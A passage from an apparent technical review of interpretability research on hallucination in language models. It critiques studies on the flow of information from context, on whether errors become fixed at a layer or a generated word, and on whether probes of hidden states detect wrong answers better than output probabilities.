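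In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern for MLPs. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write reports from up to 15 documents and cite a numbered source for each claim. They measured the length of the vector that each MLP added at the position of the source number. In both models, these vectors were longer for correct citations than for wrong ones. The researchers think stored knowledge can help confirm what a document says. ReDeEP's scores distinguished correct from wrong citations with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

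The two findings may both be right. Choosing a source number differs from stating a fact, and a long vector may change the logit-lens reading only slightly. The dataset is also small, with 93 wrong citations from one model and 107 from the other. Still, a large contribution from the MLPs can't be a general sign of contextual error. Dassen and colleagues also report that the signs of a correct citation change as models grow, but they tested only one model of each size. They used every component of the smaller model and only the most predictive quarter of the larger one, which could account for the difference.

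### Adding irrelevant text to the same question

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) controls for difficulty by keeping the question fixed and changing only the text before it. Adding "Germany's capital city is Berlin." before "The capital of Germany is" raises the score of "Berlin" by 4.8, while adding the unrelated sentence "Computers are useful." lowers it by 1.1. Since the question is the same, the added sentence must have caused the drop, so more flow from the context is not always better.

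They tested how the irrelevant text lowers the score in five models. First, they replaced the outputs of the middle-layer attention heads at the last position with the outputs the same heads produced without the irrelevant text. This restored 41 to 90 per cent of the lost score. Then they blocked the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text from the last position, which raised the score by at most 0.17. So most of the damage in these layers didn't come from attending to the irrelevant words directly. Those words may already have altered the hidden states of the question's own words, which the last position also attends to. Consistent with this, the heads most closely associated with the damage gave the right answer less support mainly because they contributed less from the question.

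Masking a head's attention doesn't stop the head from writing to the residual stream, so *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) recommends removing its output instead. But direct reading matters in some heads. When Kukreja and colleagues masked attention to the added text in about ten selected heads, the models regained on average 57 per cent of the accuracy they had lost on four other tasks. These heads were largely different from those that retrieve helpful text. Replacing all the middle-layer outputs, a cruder method, had also removed 45 to 87 per cent of the benefit of a helpful sentence.

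### Flow between steps of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they give a final summary, so the content they need may be in their own earlier text. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, measure how much each step influences later ones. For a word at position t and an earlier position k, they calculate

influence = average over heads of |A(t, k) × ∂L(t)/∂A(t, k)|

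where A(t, k) is the attention weight and L(t) is the surprisal of the word the model wrote. An attention weight of 0.6 with a derivative of 0.05 gives an influence of 0.03, while a weight of 0.2 with a derivative of −0.5 gives 0.1. They scale the influences on each word to add up to 1 and average them over all pairs of words in two steps. The result is a map of influence between steps for every layer. It doesn't show whether an earlier step made a word more or less likely, because the formula ignores the sign.

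The researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problems and found two patterns in the wrong ones. In "shallow lock-in", the early layers draw mainly on the current step and its neighbours and too little on the question. In "deep decay", the influence of the reasoning steps fades faster in the late layers, and the summary depends mostly on itself and the last few steps.

Comparing solutions to the same problem rules out differences in difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the pattern or the mistake came first. A model that has made a mistake may spend the next steps rechecking what it just wrote, which would look like lock-in. The maps average over whole solutions, so they include everything after the first mistake. Measuring the influence only up to that mistake would help show which came first.

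Xu and colleagues then changed the flow with a method called StepFlow. In the first quarter of the layers, StepFlow sets a minimum share of attention (at most 15 per cent) for the question while the model reasons, and for the reasoning while the model writes the summary. In the last quarter, it averages the value vectors of each completed step and adds 6 per cent of the result to the hidden state at the start of the next step.

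Accuracy rose in all the models they tested. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 54.9 to 66.7 per cent. That test has only 30 problems, and on the 2024 problems the same model gained 1.9 points. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, since over both years StepFlow reached 70.6 per cent, compared with 65.0 when the unmodified model used the same computation to write longer solutions.

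In one example, a model worked out the terms −468 sin θ and +36 sin θ but dropped the second when adding them, and answered 593 instead of 540. With StepFlow, it kept both terms and got 540. The paper attributes this to the first part of the method, which it says keeps earlier work available to the model. But during reasoning, that part shifts attention from all the reasoning to the question, reducing the weights on old and recent steps in the same proportion. If the model dropped the term during its reasoning, the second part more likely explains the correction, though it carries over only the step just before.

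A test with misplaced step boundaries gives better evidence about the second part. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 65.2 per cent without StepFlow, 66.7 with only the first part and 70.3 with both. When the researchers put the boundaries at random positions, the full method scored 66.8, so the second part apparently helps only when it acts between real steps.

The choice of layers has weaker support. Extending the changes from a quarter of the layers at each end to a third or a half reduced the gains, but the researchers never applied them to the middle layers alone. If the changes worked equally well there, the gains would be weak evidence of lock-in or decay. The researchers describe the link between the two patterns and the improvement as "suggestive rather than formally proved".

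## Is there a layer or a word at which an error becomes fixed?

If a fault in the information flow produces an error, there may be a last point at which the model could still have avoided it. Some researchers look for this point in the layers, and others look for it in the output. For "The capital of France is", the hidden state at "is" might give "Lyon" the highest probability from layer 20 of 32 through to the last layer. Once "Lyon" is in the output, the model may build on the error by describing the ministries there.

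No layer makes an error literally irreversible, because a researcher can change the prediction even after the last layer by patching in the hidden state from a run that gave another answer. A claim that an error becomes irreversible at some layer must therefore mean either that later layers don't reverse it when the model runs normally, or that they don't reverse it even after a perturbation of some stated size. A lens can give evidence about the first claim if researchers also count the runs in which its reading returns to the correct answer. Testing the second requires an intervention, and information flow then means a causal route.

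### Damage in the late layers

An early study found errors that enter late in the network and can be partly undone. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models prompts containing worked examples with wrong labels. In a toy version, tomato, garlic and kale might be labelled "sport" before a question about beet. They then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong labels up to layer 13, then diverged on almost every dataset. They called the layers where this happens "critical layers".

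When given wrong examples, GPT-J had an average accuracy of 37.4 per cent across 14 datasets. Removing everything after layer 16 raised it to 47.7 per cent. The logit lens's weakness in middle layers doesn't affect this result, because the accuracy was measured on the shortened model's own output. Removing only the late attention heads worked about as well, while removing only the late MLPs hardly helped.

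Halawi and colleagues then found five heads that attended to the wrong labels of similar examples. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples by 38.9 per cent on average, while removing five random heads had very little effect. So wrong examples start to lower accuracy at a critical layer, but that does not mean the error becomes fixed there. The setting is also unusual, because a model that answers "sport" is following the pattern in its prompt.

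### A commitment layer read through a lens

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, make a stronger claim about depth. They tested small models on prompts with ambiguous words. In one, the word "river" shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but Qwen3-0.6B answers as if it meant a financial bank. At each layer, their method takes the top words under the logit lens at the answer position and divides them into those that fit the context, such as "water", and those that fit the other meaning, such as "money". It then computes a contextual alignment score:

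score = Σ |cos(h, v)| over fitting words / Σ |cos(h, v)| over all the top words

Here h is the hidden state and v is a word's row in the unembedding. If two fitting words have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 and one competing word has 0.1, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The researchers count the meaning as inverted when the score falls below 0.8. The commitment layer is the first layer after this inversion from which the score stays below a fixed threshold through the final layer. In the "bank" example, the top words relate mainly to the river at layer 15 and to finance by layers 23 and 27.

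Bhatia and colleagues explain such errors as a conflict between two pathways. When a prompt mentions a trunk in a forest, an associative pathway leads from "trunk" to "car", because the two words often occur together in training text. A contextual pathway combines "trunk" with "forest" and leads to "tree". The model makes an error when the associative pathway outweighs the contextual one. They compare the pathways to fast and slow thinking, though they stress that this is an analogy. They also link the associative pathway to MLPs and the contextual one to attention, a division they take from earlier research.

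The commitment layer is defined by a score that stays low until the end, so the definition itself rules out recovery. Testing whether a drop determines the outcome would require counting how many of all the prompts whose score drops still end in a right answer. The 0.8 threshold is also lenient, because at that point four fifths of the alignment still belongs to the right meaning. The score at the last layer correlates strongly with errors (−0.86), but a logit-lens reading there is close to the model's output.

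The method's one intervention is to replace a word of the prompt and measure how the output changes. This can show that "river" affects the answer. But the change starts at the input and passes through every layer, so it can't show whether the answer could still have changed at layer 23. Bhatia and colleagues report no intervention after the commitment layer. They observed only that the lens's reading changes at that layer and doesn't change back in later ones.

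*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It examines 73 clips for which Qwen3-Omni answered correctly from the recording but wrongly from its own written caption. For one clip, it answered "lion" from the recording of a roar and "wolf" from the caption. Under the logit lens, the wrong concept took over at a median depth of 12 per cent, and in 46 of the 73 cases it did so in the first 35 per cent of the layers. The researchers conclude that the model usually settles on a wrong concept early and never revises it.

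They also describe early-layer readings as noisy. The prompt listed the possible answers, and in the first 35 per cent of the layers, the lens picked the right one 41 per cent of the time with the real recording and 38 per cent of the time in a control with silence, so these readings mostly reflected the printed text. All 73 cases had also ended in a wrong answer. This excluded cases in which an early wrong lead gave way to the right answer, so the finding that the model "never revises" reflects how the researchers chose the clips as much as how the model works.

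### Attempts to reverse a prediction

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) uses "prolepsis" to mean an early decision that no later layer corrects. To test whether such a decision is irreversible, Jacopin intervened in Gemma 2 2B, whose layers run from 0 to 25, on one rhyming prompt. Adding a feature for the word "around" in layers 22 to 25 raised its probability to 0.457. When Jacopin also added a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength, the probability of "around" rose to 0.509, while that of "back" stayed near 0.00001.

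The experiment's design doesn't support Jacopin's conclusion that the model's commitment is irrevocable. The push towards "around" continued in the same layers as the push towards "back", so the model had no finished decision to reverse. The paper reports no run with the "back" feature alone in those layers, which would show whether it could ever determine the output from there. In an earlier sweep of 136 feature pairs on the same model, 98 of the added words stayed below a probability of one in a million. Jacopin also points out that an attention head in layer 21 didn't respond to the correction, but it couldn't have, because the correction began two layers later.

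Jacopin's experiment on facts used 89 pairs of prompts that Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly. Patching the hidden states at the subject's words changed 22.5 per cent of predictions in the first four layers, 17.6 per cent in layers 8 to 11, and none of 596 in the last four. Jacopin infers that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. A simpler explanation is that the subject's content had already moved to the last position, so patching the subject's words no longer had any effect. The answer may still have been changeable at the last position. Elsewhere in the paper, adding the difference between the hidden states for France and Germany at any layer turned "Paris" into "Berlin" with a probability of 39 per cent.

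Fan and colleagues have better evidence, which suggests that errors do not become fixed early. They took ten clips that the model got wrong after they zeroed the sound, and patched hidden states from the normal run into the audio positions. Patching the layers between 35 and 80 per cent of the depth restored the right answer in nine cases. If wrong answers became fixed at 12 per cent, these patches should have failed. However, these errors came from missing sound, and an error the model makes with all the information available may be harder to reverse. Patching the last fifth of the layers restored the right answer in none of the ten cases, but by then the content had probably left the audio positions, as in Jacopin's experiment.

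The researchers also deleted one layer at a time and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Deleting the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while deleting any one interior layer lowered it by at most 10. So no single interior layer contains the answer, and a search for one faulty layer is unlikely to succeed. An error could still become fixed gradually over a range of layers. The researchers didn't check whether deleting a layer corrected any of the 73 wrong answers.

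Later layers may also counteract an error without preventing it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models answer questions that have no answer. The components that favour answering act earlier, and those that favour abstaining act later and often do not outweigh them. On this account, strengthening the later contributions might still change the outcome.

### The first generated word

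In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) looks for the point in the output at which an error becomes fixed. Akarlar sampled 20 outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts led to both true and false text. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" produced the right answer, Naypyidaw, three times and Yangon 17 times. Only four of the 27 were plain factual prompts like this one. Most contained a false premise or an invented name.

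To hold difficulty fixed, Akarlar compared runs of the same prompt, averaging the next-word probabilities over the true runs and over the false runs and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. The divergence was zero before the first generated word, and in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed it had jumped by the next prediction. Akarlar interprets this as immediate commitment to a true or false path.

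Both parts of that pattern would appear even without any commitment. The divergence has to be zero at the start because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities. After that, the texts differ, so the predictions differ too. Two true answers, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", would also diverge at once, and Akarlar didn't compare true runs with other true runs. For the Myanmar prompt, the first word of the output is the answer, so the error is "fixed" there only in the sense that the model has already made it.

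In one of the paper's examples, the true and false continuations of "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," both begin with the same word, "it". The true one then names the river before stating that it doesn't flow through Europe.

Akarlar also patched hidden states between true and false runs of eight prompts, with three trials each. Each patch replaced the state at one layer and one position, just after the first generated word:

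| Patch | Best layer | Average over 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| True state into a false run | 33.3% became true | 16.0% |
| False state into a true run | 87.5% became false | 68.5% |

Resampling these prompts without a patch gave true text 10.4 per cent of the time. Akarlar compares false text to a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave.

The asymmetry is large, but Akarlar ran controls only for the correcting direction. Patching unrelated states into false runs made few of them true. The study did not test how many true runs become false after an unrelated patch, or with no patch. Since true text was rare for these prompts, any disturbance might have returned a run to its usual false result. The last-layer patches raise the same doubt. They can affect only the choice of the next word, because no attention step remains to carry the change to later positions, yet 79.2 per cent of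 true runs became false. Either one changed word is enough to make most of these runs false, or many would have become false anyway.

The correction rates are also very noisy. The paper reports four results for the same correction, at layer 20 after the first word: 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 per cent, or 3, 5, 7 and 8 successes out of 24. Akarlar argues that correction needs sustained intervention because the rate rose from 12.5 per cent with one patched step to 33.3 per cent with four, but the single-step results alone span the same range. Akarlar acknowledges that the study covers one small model and uses small samples, and that choosing the best of 28 layers makes the peak rates exploratory.

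### Errors that lead to more errors

Long texts accumulate errors even if one error has no effect on the next. If each of 100 statements has a 0.99 probability of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is 37 per cent. Errors compound when a false statement makes later errors more likely.

Zhang and colleagues called this "snowballing" in 2023. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models tended to answer before working through them. After wrongly denying that a number was prime, for example, a model would invent factors for it. When the researchers asked about such a claim separately, the model could often recognise it as false. So the model often had the knowledge to reject the claim but didn't use it after writing the wrong answer.

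This kind of error can occur even when information flows normally through the model. Attention carries a false word forward just as it would a true one, and the model writes text consistent with it. A later step can be correct in itself and still give a false result, as when a model drops a term from a sum and then solves the remaining equation correctly. Tracing the final answer then leads back to the earlier mistake, whose cause has to be found separately.

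A written error isn't always final, either, because a model can contradict its own text later. Researchers can measure the probability that it will.

### What a stronger test would need

To find such a word, researchers could cut a text after each word, sample many new continuations from that point and record how many end in a right answer. If 40 per cent do after the fifth word, 38 per cent after the sixth, and about 3 per cent after the seventh and every later word, the seventh word would be a good candidate for a point of no return. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tracks a similar measure, the counterfactual deception rate, from sentence to sentence. In its example from a bluffing game, the rate jumps at the sentence containing the decision to deceive. For factual errors, the test would have to separate words that state the wrong answer from words that only lead up to it, because otherwise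 it would mostly find the position of the answer.

To test whether an error becomes fixed at a particular layer, researchers would start with all the runs in which a middle layer favours a wrong answer, including those that end with the right one. They would then patch the hidden state towards the right answer at successive layers, at every position that can still affect the output, keeping the size of the change constant relative to the hidden state. They would also need to show that the same change at the same layer can alter an answer that isn't yet fixed. If it can, but fails to correct the errors from some layer onwards, that would be evidence that the errors become fixed around that layer.

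Both tests need controls in both directions, with unrelated patches into true runs as well as false ones. Researchers should choose the layer before they see the results, and they should run more trials in both tests. Akarlar's best correction rate comes from 8 successes in 24 trials, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 53 per cent. A similar rate over more trials, such as 33 successes in 100, would narrow the interval to about 25 to 43 per cent.

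## Do layer-wise signals detect errors better than the model's own output does?

An error detector only has to score wrong answers higher than right ones. It doesn't need to find the cause of an error or the layer where it becomes fixed. A model's output already provides such scores with almost no extra computation, because the model computes a probability for every word it writes, and low probabilities often indicate a wrong answer. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals and usually a set of labelled answers for training, so it is worth doing only if it catches errors that the output scores miss.

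Many scores use only the model's output. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprisal of the answer's words. Other scores use the entropy at each word, the least likely word in the answer, or the model's reply when asked whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy compares the meanings of repeated samples.

Information flow in this section is mostly statistical, since the detectors only learn which patterns in the layers go with errors.

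### Three ways to turn the layers into a score

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, try to work out whether attention or the MLP did more to change the hidden state at each layer. Comparing the sizes of a(l) and m(l) would not settle this, because the MLP reads what attention has just written and may simply reinforce it. Instead, they compare where the model attended with where the hidden state moved:

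1. For one word position and one layer, average the attention weights of all the heads.
2. Subtract the hidden state before the layer from the one after it. The result is the layer's update, a(l) + m(l).
3. Measure how far the update points along the hidden state at each position in the text, and use a softmax to turn these lengths into shares.
4. Take the 20 positions with the most attention and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights and their shares of the update.

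Suppose the attention weights on three positions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.01 bits if the shares of the update are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 0.37 bits if they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The researchers take a low divergence to mean that attention drove the update, and a high one to mean that the MLP added content of its own. They average each layer's divergence over the words of the answer and train a small neural network to classify answers from these averages.

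The interpretation is doubtful because a head can transform the content it carries, so what it brings from "France" need not point in the same direction as the hidden state at "France". One of the paper's own experiments also casts doubt on it. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with equal weights in Gemma-2-9B, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full version. With equal weights, the score measures only how evenly the update is spread over the positions, so most of the signal doesn't depend on comparing attention with the update.

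*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty instead. It applies the logit lens three times at every layer, to the attention output a(l), the MLP output m(l) and the hidden state h(l), and keeps only the entropy of each reading. A model with 32 layers therefore yields 96 numbers, and the researchers train the same kind of small network on them. They expect the entropies to fall together when an answer is correct, and to stay high or fall at different depths when it is wrong. Because the method discards the words, it cannot distinguish a confident "Lyon" from a confident "Paris".

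The most elaborate detector tracks the hidden state through the layers. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) take the top word and its 32 closest competitors at each layer and subtract each competitor's row of the unembedding from the top word's row. Moving the hidden state along one of these differences changes the top word's lead over that competitor. From the differences in a window of eight layers, the researchers extract 16 main directions and describe the hidden state by its position along them. The directions differ between windows, so the researchers rotate one set of coordinates to line up with the other. They then measure how far the hidden state moves at each layer, how sharply it turns, how much attention and the MLP contribute, and how much the directions themselves change. A small recurrent network reads these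 measurements in sequence and produces a score.

### What the detectors were compared with

Zhang and colleagues tested the ICR Probe on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples from each of four datasets: HaluEval (which contains invented wrong answers), SQuAD, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TriviaQA (without its supporting documents). The probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84, and it beat five other detectors in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. It beat semantic entropy in all 12, though only by about 0.01 on TriviaQA.

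Yang and colleagues used the same three models and nearly the same datasets. TriLens had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 and was the best method in 11 of 12 combinations. Their results for Llama-3-8B include two output scores, perplexity and entropy averaged over the answer, and SAPLMA, a 2023 method that trains a classifier directly on hidden states. The last row gives the entropy of h(l) at whichever single layer worked best:

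| Method | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Average entropy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| ICR Probe | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| TriLens | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Best single layer | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the best single layer was the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output. So a single score from the output, with no trained classifier, did far better than both output baselines in the table, and better than the ICR Probe. Perhaps this is because the baselines average over the whole answer, while the lens score comes from a more informative position. TriLens beats this score by 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.05 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.28 and 0.18 for perplexity. The layer-wise signals still add something, but much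 less than they appear to when perplexity is the baseline.

On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, no single layer did nearly as well as all 96 numbers together. This is good evidence for layer-wise detection only if the classifier responds to how the model processes its own errors, and it may not. HaluEval supplies both right and wrong answers, and Yang and colleagues used its labels directly, so the models were apparently processing wrong answers that another system had written. SQuAD 2.0's labels mark whether the passage answers the question, so the classifier may be detecting answerability, as LI mostly does. In Gemma-2-9B, the best single layers for these two datasets were layers 1 and 2, counting from 0. Hidden states in such early layers contain little information beyond the current word and its neighbours, which suggests that the classifier picks up differences in wording. A useful control would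 be a classifier given only the text of the answers.

The ICR Probe's four results for Gemma-2-9B also match those in the original paper to four decimal places, although Yang and colleagues describe them as new runs and use a later version of SQuAD. The average 12-point lead over the ICR Probe may therefore partly reflect different test data.

Jeong and colleagues tested their detector on five models' own answers to HaluEval's prompts, which ChatGPT labelled. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.76 on questions with a supporting text, 0.65 to 0.70 on general prompts, 0.58 to 0.63 on summaries and 0.52 to 0.58 on dialogue. They report no detection results for an output score or a rival detector, so these results can't show whether the path through the layers adds anything. Even the best result, for Qwen2.5 on questions with a supporting text, would be hard to use in practice. The detector flagged 23 per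 cent of the answers and caught 58 per cent of the wrong ones, but only 39 per cent of the flagged answers were wrong.

The location of the signal also did not help separate true alarms from false ones. In Qwen2.5, the detector's strongest evidence came from the same early layer in all true alarms and 99.6 per cent of false ones. Some correct answers evidently produce the same burst of movement as wrong ones.

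All three detectors learn from labelled answers, whereas perplexity and entropy come straight from the model, so part of the detectors' advantage may come from the labels. Researchers could check this by training the same small network twice, first on output scores such as the lowest probability, the average entropy and the length of the answer, and then on those scores plus the layer-wise numbers. Any improvement the second time would come from the layers.

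### Does the signal come from the question or the answer?

A probe that reads the hidden state at an answer could be detecting whether the answer fits the question, or whether it looks true by itself. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. Their experiment is causal, but it tests effects on the probe's prediction, not on the model's answer.

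Researchers trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. Then they blocked attention to the key words of the question in every layer up to the one the probe reads. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". If the probe's prediction changed, they called the case "question-anchored", and otherwise "answer-anchored". Blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question had much less effect.

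Two further experiments were consistent with this division. When Luo and colleagues replaced the question's key words with those of another question, the probe's verdict flipped more often in question-anchored cases. When they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone, the probe's scores hardly changed in answer-anchored cases. But all these interventions keep the original question from the probe, so cases sorted by one of them should respond similarly to the others. Better evidence comes from a test done before the sorting, which used gradients to estimate how much the question's key words influenced the verdict. The distribution of these estimates had two peaks, one close to zero and one much higher, as we would expect if the cases form two groups rather than a continuous range.

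Question-anchored answers were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. The researchers conclude that the signal comes from the question when the model has learned the fact, and from the answer when it hasn't. The way they sorted the answers could produce some of this pattern by itself. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe towards "wrong", that push can flip only answers the probe had classified as right, and most of those will be correct. Comparing the two groups among answers that the probe originally classified the same way would remove this problem.

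The same concern applies to what the paper calls the model's "self-awareness". Using the unaltered hidden states, a second probe could predict which group a case belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in three of the models. If the groups differ in how often the answers are right, a probe can partly predict the group from the same features that predict correctness.

The distinction still helped with detection. The researchers trained multipliers that strengthened or weakened attention from the answer to the question, depending on the predicted group, and applied them only when running the probe. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC range from 0.70–0.89 to 0.79–0.94.

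### What remains after controlling for confidence

A probe can seem to detect errors well while mostly repeating what the output probabilities already show. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for confidence. The probe predicts the model's loss on each word of Wikipedia text, which is the surprisal of the actual next word. Carmichael ranked the words by probe score and by loss, then removed from both rankings whatever the model's highest next-word probability and the length of the hidden state could predict. The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains of the two rankings.

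Controlling for the output probability reduced the correlation between the middle-layer signal and the coming loss from 0.514 to 0.289 in the smallest GPT-2. Across 14 models, the correlation fell by an average of 60.3 per cent, with a range of 44 to 76 per cent. A stricter control also removed whatever a small network could predict from the last layer's hidden states, which reduced the correlation in GPT-2 to 0.140. So a middle layer contained some information about the coming loss that neither the output probability nor this network captured.

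The 60 per cent figure doesn't directly apply to false answers. Loss and confidence are closely linked, since a model that puts most of its probability on one word usually has a low loss. A high loss also isn't an error in the ordinary sense. "My sister lives in" can be followed by any of hundreds of cities, and the model isn't wrong to expect a different one from the one in the text. Confidence may account for less of the signal when a probe predicts whether an answer is true.

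How much signal remained also depended on the model. The partial correlation was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but only 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two have the same number of layers, number of heads and hidden size. Something about the training must therefore matter too, so the paper's title is too strong. Carmichael has better evidence that architecture matters from Pythia, a family of models trained in much the same way. All three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads ended near 0.10, while the six other models were between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the three, the signal was strong early in training and then mostly disappeared, even as the model's predictions kept improving. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the number of heads, but they show that a detector developed on one model may find much less signal in another.

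Carmichael also counted the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed, defining an error as a word with a loss above the median. When each method flagged 20 per cent of words, these made up 14.9 per cent of all GPT-2's errors. Random flagging would also catch some of the errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches 35 of 100 errors, a monitor that flags 20 per cent of words at random will catch about 13 of the remaining 65. Carmichael calculated a random baseline of 13.0 per cent, so the probe beat random flagging by 1.9 percentage points. When each method flagged 10 per cent of words, the difference was 2.7 points.

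Carmichael applied the probe to three sets of questions without further training. In seven of nine tests, it caught 10.9 to 13.4 per cent of the errors that confidence missed. Carmichael describes this as about one error in eight but did not calculate random baselines for these tasks, so the figure doesn't show that the probe is better than chance at finding such errors.

### The choice of output score

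The strongest evidence against the claim that hidden states detect errors better than the model's output comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*. Using 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones, then used the resulting direction to score new answers. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice knowledge tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU.

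The direction scored below the best output baseline in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. With 200 labelled questions instead of 50, it still trailed by 8.2 to 12.8 points. A logistic-regression probe did no better than the simple direction. The researchers conclude that, on these tests, the direction is a readout of the decision the model has already made.

In the winning baselines, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and researchers compare the probabilities of the letters. Cloze scoring instead compares the probabilities of the answers' full text. The direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 combinations. So with the same models and tests, hidden states appear to contain more or less information than the output, depending on how researchers score the output.

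Cloze scoring uses the probability of an answer's text, which depends on its wording as well as its truth, so "Paris" can score much higher than "the city of Paris". Asking the model to answer with an option's letter avoids this problem and lets it compare the options before it answers.

In Luo and colleagues' results on open questions, the probe's lead depends heavily on the baseline. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.89. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.56. The average score of the answer's words before the softmax gave 0.75, and the lowest of these scores gave 0.85, close to the probe. On HotpotQA, however, the probe had a large lead over even the best output score, with 0.82 against 0.62.

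Gekhman and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues'. Their 2025 study of three open models, *Inside-Out*, paired right answers to a question with wrong ones and defined a model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They scored the answers once with output probabilities and once with a probe on hidden states. On average, the models showed about 40 per cent more knowledge with the probe than with output probabilities. This gap is relative, so it would be 40 per cent if the output probabilities ranked 50 per cent of pairs correctly and the probe ranked 70 per cent correctly. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples.

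The two studies can both be right because they tested the models' output on different tasks. In a multiple-choice test the model only has to recognise the right answer, but Gekhman and colleagues' questions had no options, so the model had to produce it. A model can fail to produce an answer that it would recognise, and a probe that scores a finished answer tests something closer to recognition. Part of the 40 per cent gap may therefore come from the difference between recognising and producing an answer, rather than from knowledge that no output could express. Giving the same models the same candidate answers in a lettered list would show how much of the gap remains.

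TruthfulQA was the exception in Armstrong and colleagues' study. Its questions invite answers based on popular misconceptions, and the direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Hidden states plausibly add more information when a model has learned a falsehood well, because the model is then confident in a wrong answer. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues studied fit this pattern, since the answer's probability was useless for detecting them while hidden states were somewhat informative.

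However, most of the advantage on TruthfulQA did not depend on the question, since a direction computed from the answers alone kept 96 per cent of the accuracy. The direction also worked on separate true and false statements without further training, so it probably doesn't just reflect the style of TruthfulQA's answers. This looks like the answer-anchored signal that Luo and colleagues describe, which a probe detects from the answer alone. The advantage vanished in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to detect errors as well as this signal does. If that trend continues, the clearest evidence for using hidden states may apply mainly to smaller models.

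### Transfer to other tasks and realistic answers

Developers rarely have labelled errors from the exact task they want a detector for, so Zhang and colleagues trained the ICR Probe on one dataset and tested it on another. For Llama-3-8B, a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 on new TriviaQA questions, while probes trained on the other three datasets had between 0.57 and 0.63. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.77 and the others scored between 0.64 and 0.69. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.70 for both models. In this test, a layer-wise detector trained on a different task was worse than the simplest output score.

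TriLens transferred better, with an average AUROC of 0.85 on datasets it had not trained on, compared with 0.91 on those it had, and it never fell below 0.79. But the datasets all consist of short answers to questions, and Yang and colleagues balanced the right and wrong examples in each. If the supplied wrong answers share features across datasets, a classifier could also rely on those features in datasets it had not trained on.

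Some signals may not transfer because they measure different things. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions from the three knowledge tests were similar to one another but nearly perpendicular to those from TruthfulQA. A detector trained on ordinary knowledge questions would therefore barely detect the signal that worked on misconceptions. Carmichael's probe had this problem on the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models, close to guessing. Armstrong and colleagues succeeded on the same benchmark with a direction they had estimated from its labelled answers.

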